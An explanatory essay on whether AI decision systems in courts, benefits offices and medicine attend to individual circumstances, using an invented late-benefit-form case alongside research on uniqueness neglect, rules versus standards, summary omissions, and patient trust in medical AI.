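# Whether AI Judges and Decision Aids Attend to Individual Circumstances

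## What people fear and what would count as attending to a case

Hospitals, courts and public offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions about individual people, and sometimes to make them. Many people expect these systems to treat them as an average case. Some researchers have measured this expectation in patients and members of the public. Others have tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, actually ignore the details that distinguish one case from another. An invented case helps to separate what people expect from what the models do.

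A tenant who receives a housing benefit must return a review form each year, and this year's is due on 14 March. The benefit ends if the form is late, unless the claimant had good cause, which includes a serious illness that kept her from contacting the office. Her form arrives on 18 March. The office ends her benefit, although her file contains a discharge letter showing that she was in hospital from 10 to 16 March after an emergency operation.

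The scheme is fictional, but rules like this are ordinary. *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers late appeals against Social Security decisions. One of its examples of good cause is a claimant too ill to make contact even through a friend or relative. A judgment published by The National Archives quotes a similar British rule for universal credit, the main working-age benefit. The government must extend the time for a late claim, by up to a month, if illness or another listed circumstance meant the person could not reasonably have claimed earlier.

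### The fear in medicine and in law

People fear that an AI provider is less able than a human to take account of their own characteristics and circumstances. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) named this belief uniqueness neglect in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, and traced much of patients' reluctance to use medical AI to it. Rowe's *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI* quotes two of the three researchers as saying that people picture such care as "suited to treat an average patient". According to NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, the researchers applied the term "medical AI" to any machine that uses an algorithm or statistical model for perceptual, cognitive or conversational work in patient care. The belief could therefore be true of only some of these machines.

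Lawyers voice a similar worry. *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (IANS, 2026) reports that in September 2026 N. V. Anjaria, a judge of India's Supreme Court, accepted that AI can find patterns across hundreds of cases but denied that it can decide what should happen in a particular one. A writer in The Nation (2026) makes a different objection, that robot judges are "just computing" and cannot give people the sense that anyone has heard their argument. The idea behind this objection comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. As *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) explains it, law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to their situation. A machine that restored the tenant's benefit because of the discharge letter would have met Anjaria's objection, but the tenant might still feel that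 nobody had listened.

How much a machine affects a decision depends on its role. A decision aid recommends or drafts a decision that a person then makes, while an AI judge makes the decision itself. By this definition, an automated benefits system that stops the tenant's payments without an officer's involvement is an AI judge, even though no court is involved. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found both roles in the United States in 2022. Algorithms recommended criminal sentences in some states without determining them, and automated systems could be the primary decision-makers in some administrative settings, such as ending welfare benefits. Some courts now prohibit even decision aids. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) reports that Quebec's courts adopted guidelines in 2026 that let judges use generative AI to revise or translate their own text and to find information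 in specified sources, but not to analyse facts, determine an outcome or draft reasons.

### From a written file to a decision

Suppose the benefits office gives the tenant's file to a language model. Software joins the documents to instructions, such as the scheme's rules and a request for a decision, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large mathematical function. Its numerical settings come from training on enormous amounts of text, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. It turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts each list, layer after layer, using the lists for other tokens, so that "late" in one document can combine with "inpatient" in another. It then produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer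 is complete. The decision is the part of the answer that grants or refuses the claim. Many current models produce a lot of working before the answer, and this working becomes part of the text that shapes the answer.

A scoring formula works quite differently. It takes a fixed list of inputs, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The benefit ends if the score S passes a threshold. If the only inputs are days late, earlier missed deadlines and months on the benefit, a hospital stay cannot affect anyone's result, and anyone who has the formula can see this in advance. The popular fear is accurate for such a formula, because two claimants with the same three numbers get the same score whatever else has happened to them.

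Any word in the file can influence a language model's answer, including a circumstance that no official foresaw, and so can a spelling mistake or the order of the documents. The model has no list showing how much weight it gives to "hospital", so to learn whether the hospital stay mattered, someone has to change that detail and run the file again.

### Five places where a detail can be lost

The hospital stay might never enter the file. The review form may have boxes for rent and income but none for why a form is late, and the tenant may never send in the discharge letter. Improving the model would not fix this, so the office has to ask tenants why their forms are late.

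A summary can also leave out a relevant circumstance, and a model that decides from that summary can't take it into account. Models that help with decisions often write summaries or work from them. *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), a decision aid for consumer disputes in India, summarizes the complaint and the other side's written statement under headings such as issues, evidence and remedies sought. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges, giving them the facts, a summary of the legal issue and arguments that another model had written for each side.

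The best counts of how often this happens come from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record did not support. The gap was smaller in another evaluation it cites, of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, in which 47 per cent of summaries contained omissions and 42 per cent contained hallucinations.

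Omissions are also hard for a second model to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and asked checking models to score them against the transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight checker designs distinguished the flawed note from the sound one with scores of 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When the error was a missing fact, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.63. The researchers attribute the drop to a missing fact leaving no text to point to. Having the checker list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note, helped, but even the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions.

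A legal summary can fail in the same way even when it states the result correctly. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests built on Korean court work, includes a case about a contract that was void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to make it. One summary gave that holding but left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it. The model Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary, but expert annotators rejected it because the missing passages were legally essential.

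Next, the detail may reach the model intact but have no effect on the decision. If someone removed the discharge letter from the tenant's file and ran the file again, the model would return the same refusal in much the same words. A reader can't detect this from a single decision. *Right First Time*, the Scottish Government's guide to lawful decisions for public authorities, warns of a milder failure, in which an official considers everything relevant but gives one factor disproportionate weight. For example, four days' lateness could count for far more than an emergency operation.

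Sometimes a rule overrides a detail that would otherwise have counted. The office's instructions might require a refusal whenever a form is more than three days late, or ordinary code might impose one after the model has answered. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) treats "applying a rigid policy" as a separate error from ignoring relevant considerations. But an override is a fault only where the law allows exceptions. The universal credit regulation caps the extension at one month, so a claimant who spent three months in hospital cannot recover the other two, however carefully anyone studies the file.

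The last place is the explanation. The tenant's refusal letter might contain the sentence "We have taken your hospital stay into account." A language model can produce that sentence whether or not the stay affected the result. But the sentence can also be true, since a decision-maker might weigh the stay and conclude that the tenant could have telephoned from the ward. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether any version of the stay, such as a week in intensive care, would have changed the answer.

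### Material and immaterial details

All this assumes that the hospital stay should count. A material detail is a fact about the case that should change the decision under the applicable law, guideline or standard. Facts or wording that should not change the decision are immaterial. Courts draw a similar distinction. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), a libel case, the US Supreme Court held that only disputes over facts that "might affect the outcome of the suit under the ..." can prevent judgment without a trial.

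Whether a detail is material therefore depends on the rule. Suppose the tenant had been well and her partner had been in hospital. The eCFR page lists serious illness in the immediate family among its examples of good cause. But when a claimant relied on his partner's illness under the universal credit regulation, the Upper Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals in Britain, accepted the government's argument that the clause on illness covers only the claimant's own. A model that gave the partner's illness no weight would be right under the universal credit regulation but wrong under the rule on the eCFR page. Materiality also doesn't measure how much a fact matters to the person, who may care most about something the rule leaves out.

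Responsiveness means changing the decision, in the right direction and by an appropriate amount, when a material detail changes. With the discharge letter in the file, the tenant should keep her benefit. If the letter showed a stay in January, she should probably lose it. If she was in hospital for one week in March but returned the form in September, the stay would excuse a short delay but hardly the whole summer. The Scottish Government guide accepts that reasonable people may lawfully reach different conclusions from the same facts, so responsiveness is easiest to judge where the effect of a detail is beyond dispute.

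People fear flattening, which means giving the typical answer to a case whose material details call for a different one. A system can do this and still have high overall accuracy. If 95 of every 100 late forms come from people without good cause, a system that refuses all 100 is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about everyone who had good cause.

A decision-maker can also fail by reacting to things that should not matter, such as the tenant's nationality or the quality of her grammar. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes to criminal cases by whether they should alter the outcome. A change from negligence to intent, or a fact that establishes self-defence, should alter it, but the defendant's wealth, a paraphrase of the same facts or an irrelevant expert opinion should not. The paper reports that existing legal models react to irrelevant changes and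 also confuse related offences whose legal elements differ. A system that gives different answers to people whose cases are legally alike can seem attentive to individuals, even though the differences have nothing to do with their relevant circumstances.

### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about AI and the individual case often run together four questions:

1. Do people believe that AI neglects their circumstances?
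2. Do models respond to circumstances at all?
3. Do they respond to the right ones?
4. Can an affected person check the decision and have it corrected?

Only experiments on people can answer the first question, but they do not answer the other three. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge could remove the effect of uniqueness neglect by describing the AI's care as personalised, which did not change the AI itself. Altering a file and comparing the decisions is enough to answer the second question. The third also requires a standard for which alterations should matter. The fourth concerns the office as much as the model, because a tenant who never learns that the discharge letter went missing cannot point it out.

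Human decision-makers face the last three questions too, as one British dispute shows. A man who had claimed universal credit late appealed to the Upper Tribunal, arguing, among other things, that a lower tribunal had considered only the physical obstacles to claiming earlier. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back and invited evidence on his health, language ability, knowledge of the benefits system and all other relevant circumstances. In October 2024 a new judge heard him in person and again refused to extend the time limit for claiming, according to a later Upper Tribunal decision. He then sought permission to appeal again, this time over how the tribunal had interpreted the regulation.

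## Arguments about rules, patterns and the individual case

The universal credit regulation lists the circumstances that excuse a late claim, and sooner or later someone will have a good reason that is not on the list. Aristotle described this problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. He argued that laws use general terms, and that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. Human affairs vary too much for better drafting to fix this. When a law's wording leads to a result that its makers did not foresee, he said, the judge should decide as they would have if they had known of the case. He called this equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

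### Rules and standards

Modern lawyers treat the problem of individual circumstances as a choice between rules and standards. "The benefit ends if the form is more than three days late" is a rule, while "unless the claimant had good cause" is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, and officials or judges work out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that recur often in similar form. But a deadline meant to end payments to claimants who no longer qualify will also end them for a tenant who still qualifies but missed the deadline because of surgery.

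Discretion also has drawbacks, because officials who can make exceptions will make different ones. In a 1981 study described in *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases and unanimously chose prison in only three. Judges' implicit biases can also affect bail decisions, assessments of witnesses' credibility and the severity of sentences, according to research surveyed in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025). Some writers conclude that courts should hand such decisions to machines, which would at least be consistent. Peluso Lopes disagrees because AI systems also make biased errors, which are hard to detect, and one system can spread them further than any single judge could.

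Equity and consistency conflict less than this dispute suggests. Equity requires the benefits office to treat the tenant, who was in hospital, differently from someone who forgot the form. The office can do this and still be consistent, as long as it treats other claimants who were in hospital the same way. An official who makes exceptions only for articulate claimants is neither equitable nor consistent.

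### The broken leg

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether experts should overrule a formula. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Paul Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema one night. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that its data included none. A person doesn't need such data, because they know that a broken leg makes it hard to get about, including to the cinema.

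Meehl nevertheless favoured formulas. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, reviews nearly 100 comparisons in which formulas equalled or beat clinicians. In one series of studies, Lewis Goldberg asked clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the results of a personality questionnaire. The best clinician was right 67 per cent of the time, while a formula that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right 70 per cent of the time. Goldberg later gave participants the formula's answer for each patient and let them overrule it. All of them would have done better by always accepting it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions, so more of their corrections are wrong than right.

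Later evidence mostly favours formulas over human judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Clinicians were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied US bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but the other 10 per cent did better, so some people can recognise real exceptions.

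A broken leg is an unusually good exception because it is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. A clinician's impression that a patient seems determined to recover is neither easy to verify nor almost certain to predict the outcome. But all these studies concern predictions, which researchers can later check against what happened, and whether the tenant had good cause is not a prediction. If the scheme excuses serious illness, an officer who acts on the discharge letter is applying the scheme, and evidence that experts override forecasts too often is no reason to ignore the letter.

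### When the decision-maker reads free text

A language model removes part of Meehl's problem. It doesn't need an input labelled "broken leg", because the words can appear in the file, and the link between broken legs and staying at home is common in the text models are trained on. But a model trained on thousands of cases in which forms were filed late without good cause might still reject the tenant's claim, even though her file mentions the operation.

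The reply from Dawes, Faust and Meehl now applies to language models as well. A model that can react to anything in a file can also find exceptions that aren't there, for instance by making one for a well-written but irrelevant story of hardship. It is also less reliable than a formula. Peluso Lopes contrasts rule-based systems, which always return the same output for the same input, with language models, whose outputs can vary. The evidence that formulas beat experts therefore does not automatically support replacing experts with language models, and none of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues combined tested one.

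### Treating people as individuals

Some philosophers think that officials owe people an individual judgment even where a general rule would be just as accurate. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), calls this individual justice, meaning that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits and not merely generalise from earlier ones. Binns argues that a system that predicts from past data cannot do this by itself, which is a reason to give a human some discretion. Binns accepts that this discretion can conflict with consistency. Some statutes require individual consideration.

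Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) makes the main objection, which is that all judgment generalises. An officer who accepts the tenant's discharge letter assumes that such letters are usually genuine and that people recovering from emergency surgery usually can't deal with forms. The officer has no other way to reason about a stranger. On this view, officials can only choose between coarser and finer generalisations, and an official who claims to look only at the individual is generalising without noticing.

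Other philosophers define the duty so that it survives this objection. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), holds that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By this standard, the scoring formula fails the tenant because it leaves out a letter in her file, not because it uses statistics. A language model that uses the whole file could meet this standard better than an officer who skims it.

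Benjamin Eidelson sets a more demanding standard in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). A decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has shaped her life through her choices, and must not treat her as incapable of choosing otherwise. Suppose the office doubts that the tenant would have returned the form on time even in good health, because most people in her district return theirs late. If she has returned every previous form early, the office would wrong her by relying on the district's record and ignoring hers, even if such guesses are usually right.

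Both definitions depend largely on which information affected the decision, and someone can investigate that by changing the file and seeing whether the decision changes. Binns's version is harder for any machine to satisfy, but if Schauer is right, human officers may not satisfy it either.

### Two biases and poetic justice

Doctors have a similar duty. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, warns that digital medicine could lose sight of the individual patient and names two biases that might contribute to this. A system shows personality neglect bias when it systematically ignores a person's psychological make-up, habits or preferences, for example by recommending a treatment without considering how the patient copes with illness. Homogenization bias arises when a system optimises for average outcomes or majority patterns, so its recommendations suit typical patients but fail unusual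 ones.

A system that homogenizes patients almost always neglects some of their individual traits. But a system could neglect personality without homogenizing patients, for example by tailoring every dose to age, genes and kidney function while ignoring that a patient would accept a shorter life in exchange for fewer side effects. Both are faults in systems, whereas uniqueness neglect is a belief about systems. Stier presents the argument as a warning and says it does not rest on empirical evidence.

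Stier also distinguishes the claim that a system has worked for a population from the claim that it has worked for this patient. Experience can support only the first, because the patient has never followed the system's advice before. The same problem arises when a doctor prescribes a familiar drug to a new patient, but Stier argues that it matters little when people understand how a treatment works. It matters much more when nobody understands the algorithm, and most when the algorithm keeps changing. Having a doctor make the final decision may not solve this problem, because a doctor who can't tell why a system recommended something will struggle to adapt the recommendation to the patient, and may assume that the computer is right.

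The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha is more hopeful about generative AI, at least as an aid to human judges. Smuha starts from *Poetic Justice* (1995), in which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that reading novels develops the imagination judges need to understand lives unlike their own. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), Smuha's ideal judge knows the law but also acknowledges the parties' individuality and dignity, uses emotion to understand the case more fully, and exercises imagination. Older kinds of AI seem to conflict with this ideal. Generative AI can mimic some of these human qualities, so Smuha thinks using it responsibly could strengthen a judge's own capacities. For example, a judge might ask a model to describe the missed deadline from the tenant's point of view.

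Smuha also describes how relying on the technology could undermine the ideal, and concludes that the effect depends on a system's design, purpose and deployment. One suggested remedy is a "frictional" approach to design and use, which presumably means tools that make judges stop and think before accepting an answer.

### What a model outputs and what a model is

Suppose an experienced officer and a language model reach the same decision on every version of the tenant's file: with the letter, without it, with a stay in January, and with any other change anyone thinks to make. Suppose also that these decisions are always right. Any remaining objection to the model must then be about what the model is.

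Most of the objections so far would disappear if an AI system's outputs were good. Aristotle's worry about general rules, Meehl's broken-leg example and homogenization bias all concern wrong answers in unusual cases. Researchers can look for homogenization bias by giving a system atypical patients, and for personality neglect by changing a patient's stated preferences and checking whether the recommendation changes. Stier suggests that AI may be generally unable to reflect personality, but that is a possible explanation of bad outputs and would lose its force if the outputs were good.

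*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) objects that even an AI system that accurately predicted how a good judge would decide a case would be relying on correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts, whereas a valid judicial decision has to rest on reasons. A defender of the system could reply that if its decision changes whenever a legally relevant fact changes, and only then, it is responding to reasons in the sense that matters to the person whose case is being decided. The disagreement is then about whether the decision-maker must also understand those reasons, and further tests of the system's decisions would not settle it.

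Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson object on different grounds. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they claim that judgment in a liberal democracy needs "role-reversibility", meaning that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A language model will never fall ill and miss a deadline or depend on housing benefit, as an officer might, and improving its decisions would not change this.

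The remaining arguments are harder to classify. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) grants that AI can present facts, summarise evidence and state the law like a judge, but denies that it can effectively take on a judge's role. If that role is to reach and explain sound decisions, Paar's claim is about outputs, and evidence could overturn it. But if a judge must also be a person who answers for the decision, no output would be enough to qualify AI for the role. Smuha's ideal concerns both the output and the person judging. Observers can check whether a decision acknowledges the parties' individuality, but Smuha describes some of the virtues behind it as inherently human.

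Objections based on what a model is apply more strongly to AI judges than to decision aids, because a human using an aid still makes the final decision. That person can understand the reasons for the decision and could one day be in the claimant's position. This protection is weak if the human approves whatever the aid drafts. These objections do not support the popular fear that AI overlooks people's circumstances, since they would apply just as strongly to a machine that took every circumstance into account.

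### What AI developers tell their models

AI companies face Aristotle's problem when they decide how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic publishes and uses in training its Claude models, compares clear rules with good judgment. Rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules often don't cover unforeseen situations, and following them rigidly can lead to bad results. The constitution generally favours judgment and reserves rules for cases where errors would be very serious, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

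One reason for this preference for judgment is how training generalises. A model that learns always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. Lawfare links the preference to Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, and counts only seven absolute prohibitions in the document, including one on helping to create weapons of mass destruction.

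OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people the model's work affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models should use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

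The Spec limits the model's own judgment more than the constitution does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character. According to a passage he quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), models that follow instructions only literally fail in cases that nobody fully anticipated, but a model also shouldn't privately decide what someone "really" wants. It should raise whatever the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

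If the benefits office told such a model to refuse every form more than three days late, the model should probably point out the discharge letter to the office rather than quietly grant the claim. In the constitution's terms, the office giving the instructions would be a "principal", on whose behalf Claude acts, and the tenant would be a third party whose interests Claude should still give weight to. Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

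## Experiments with patients on trust in medical AI

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge published the paper that named uniqueness neglect. It is still the starting point for experiments on whether and why patients avoid medical AI. They ran eleven experiments, in which participants mostly judged short descriptions of a medical service that either a doctor or a machine would provide.

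### Choosing between a doctor and a machine

In study 1, the researchers offered more than 200 business students a free assessment of their stress levels. Each student read about only one provider, and the stated accuracy was the same for both. About 40 per cent signed up when the provider was a doctor, compared with about 27 per cent when it was a computer. In study 2, participants were willing to pay more to switch from a machine to a comparable doctor than to switch the other way.

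European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* reports a similar gap in what people would pay for skin checks. The median participant would pay €5 for AI alone, €20 if a dermatologist also took part remotely, and €50 to see a dermatologist in person. Some of that €50 presumably reflects the value of a physical examination, so study 2 better measures how people feel about the AI.

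In Studies 3A to 3C, participants chose between two providers, X and Y, for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker implant. X was always human, while Y was human for some participants and a computer for others. Y's record was equal to X's, slightly better or much better. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a stronger preference for Y. They favoured a better Y less strongly when it was a computer. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge concluded that people resisted medical AI even when they knew it performed better.

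Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, disagreed. The comparison showed that people want a better computer less than they want a better doctor, but not that they would choose a worse doctor over a better computer. To test this, Pezzo and Beckstead compared the ratings with 4, the point of no preference, using the published averages and assuming groups of equal size. The table gives the average preference for the computer, with the lower 95 per cent confidence limit in brackets.

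| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker implant | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

Even the lower limits are all above 4, though the first is only just above it. Pezzo and Beckstead also compared effect sizes using partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside. It was 0.445 to 0.479 for the providers' relative accuracy and 0.131 to 0.222 for whether Y was a person or a computer.

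Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They argued that being a machine counts against a provider, but that a low price or a good record can make up for it. They cited study 4, in which participants repeatedly chose among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81, 84 or 87 per cent) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). These choices were used to estimate how much each attribute added to a provider's appeal. The average estimates were −29.78 for a robotic provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. They took this to mean that the type of provider mattered most, closely followed by accuracy.

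That ranking depends on the options participants were given. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and would probably have mattered more if the range had been wider. Preferences also varied widely among participants. The standard deviation for the robotic provider was 52.23, so if the scores followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the robot.

Pezzo and Beckstead were right about studies 3A to 3C, and the reply accepts that a large enough advantage in performance can persuade people to choose AI. Harvard Business Review's popular account of the research, *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?*, was less careful, describing patients as reluctant to use medical AI "even when it outperforms human doctors". In a passage that Rowe quotes, Longoni and Morewedge added that patients preferred a human even when this meant a greater risk of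 a wrong diagnosis or a surgical complication. Study 4 may support this where the difference in risk is small, but the average participant in studies 3A to 3C chose the machine when it was safer.

In a second commentary, *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) wrote that they knew of more than 25 articles citing the 2019 paper, none of which mentioned this caveat. A few cited the paper as evidence that people avoid AI even when it is more accurate. Pezzo and Beckstead also suggested that accuracy figures might not persuade patients who think of themselves as unusual and doubt that a machine's record applies to them.

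### Whether uniqueness is the reason

Study 5 fits that suggestion, since resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. But researchers can't assign a sense of uniqueness at random, and people who feel more unique may also differ in other ways, such as how much they worry about their health.

Study 6 used mediation analysis, a statistical method for asking whether one thing affects another by way of a third. It divides the effect of having a machine as the provider into two parts:

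total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is how much more people worry about neglect when the provider is a machine, and b is how willingness to use the service changes as that worry grows, among people who read about the same kind of provider. Their product is the part of the provider's effect on willingness that occurs through this worry. Study 6 found such an indirect effect.

If a study randomly assigns people to read about a machine, *a* measures the effect of that reading on their worry that a computer would not understand their case. The study doesn't randomly assign the worry, so *b* is only a correlation between worrying and refusing the service. Someone who simply dislikes computers might refuse the service and then, when asked, agree that a computer would not understand her case. The analysis would give the same result as if the worry had caused her refusal. A mediation analysis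 can count against an explanation if *a* or *b* is close to zero, but it can't prove that the worry causes the refusal.

The order of the steps is also an assumption. The four studies in *Uniqueness neglect on consumer resistance to AI* (Mou, Xu and Hu, 2023) use a different order, in which neglect of people's uniqueness damages trust and the loss of trust produces resistance. One can just as easily imagine distrust coming first and leading people to expect neglect.

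Experiments that try to change the worry itself are more informative. According to Xing's *Notes on Longoni et al (2019)*, resistance to the AI disappeared in study 7 when the researchers described its care as "personalized and tailored to your unique characteristics". In study 8, people showed no resistance when they chose for someone else, whom Xing describes as an average person, but resisted again when the other person was unusual.

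Study 8 is probably the best evidence that uniqueness matters, because a general dislike of computers should lead people to avoid them for others as well as for themselves. Study 7 is harder to interpret, because the word "personalised" might also suggest a newer or better system.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, identified a source of resistance besides uniqueness neglect. People find algorithms hard to understand and believe they understand doctors better, but they overestimate how well they understand how doctors reach a diagnosis. Briefly explaining how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it.

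The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* reports that people were more reluctant to follow an AI's advice, compared with a human's, when told that their symptoms needed no care than when told that the symptoms might be urgent. The effect was stronger in people with more health anxiety. Some of them may have feared that the AI had missed something specific to them, but ordinary caution about a reassuring answer would produce much the same result.

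### Putting a doctor in charge

Study 9 found no resistance when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. This suggests an easy remedy, but later evidence is less encouraging.

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, surveyed 2,675 US adults, oversampling Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents. Respondents imagined that their family doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea and wanted a second opinion, either from a specialist or from a clinic where AI did all the analysis. The researchers randomly varied eight details of the story. When the results were weighted to match the US population, 52.9 per cent of respondents chose the specialist.

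In some versions, the family doctor promised to explain the results and incorporate them into the final opinion. In the others, patients would get an electronic message with the diagnosis and next steps. The promise did not make people more likely to choose the AI clinic. The odds of choosing it were 12 per cent lower with the promise (odds ratio 0.88), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected the promise to help and called this their most surprising result.

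It does not directly contradict study 9, which changed the AI's own role. Here, the doctor promised to explain and incorporate the results "from either clinic", so the promise might have made the specialist more appealing too. But if people fear a machine deciding alone, a doctor's promise to make the final judgment should have helped the AI clinic more than the specialist.

Respondents were more likely to choose the AI when told that studies had proved it more accurate than specialists, with an odds ratio of 1.48. If 42 per cent of a group would otherwise choose AI, that would raise the figure to about 52 per cent. In interviews before the survey, however, most of 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona, chose only the oncologist over an AI laboratory that the interviewers described as more accurate. Pezzo and Beckstead's averages suggest that most people would not make that choice, but 24 patients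 from one city are too few to settle the matter.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of combining a doctor with AI depends on which is added to the other, and that adding a doctor to an AI service makes it more attractive. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a December 2024 survey of 3,000 US adults in which researchers varied the features of medical AI and recorded people's choices. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* reports that participants were 18.4 per cent more likely to book a visit with AI if a clinician was present, and 32.5 per cent more likely to trust AI that performed at least as well as a professional. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that accuracy outweighed every other feature.

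Adding AI to a doctor's care, however, often makes it less attractive to patients. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* gave 2,280 participants identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. They rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from AI, whether alone or together with a doctor. *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds* (Halsey, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 1,276 US adults saw fictitious advertisements for doctors. They were less willing to book appointments with doctors who advertised using AI, even for administrative work.

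*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a US survey of 524 adults, found a similar pattern in stated preferences. For a complex case, 62.8 per cent most trusted a doctor who made the diagnosis without AI, 26.7 per cent most trusted a doctor who consulted AI afterwards, and 7.8 per cent preferred AI to go first with a doctor checking. So a doctor's involvement makes medical AI more acceptable, but it probably doesn't remove resistance as completely as study 9 suggested.

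### Whether the fear has weakened

General resistance to AI seems to have declined. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants across medicine and many other fields, and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations, a small preference for humans. According to the accompanying tables, *Descriptive Statistics*, the average was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, judgments of AI's competence had become neutral, at 0.02, but people's feelings and behaviour still favoured humans. Over the whole period, the average was −0.19 for healthcare, −0.45 for legal and public-safety uses, and −0.40 for social welfare.

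These tables offer some support for study 9, because resistance was close to zero when the AI had limited autonomy. The evidence on uniqueness is less clear, because resistance averaged −0.13 when the AI recognised people's uniqueness and −0.24 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

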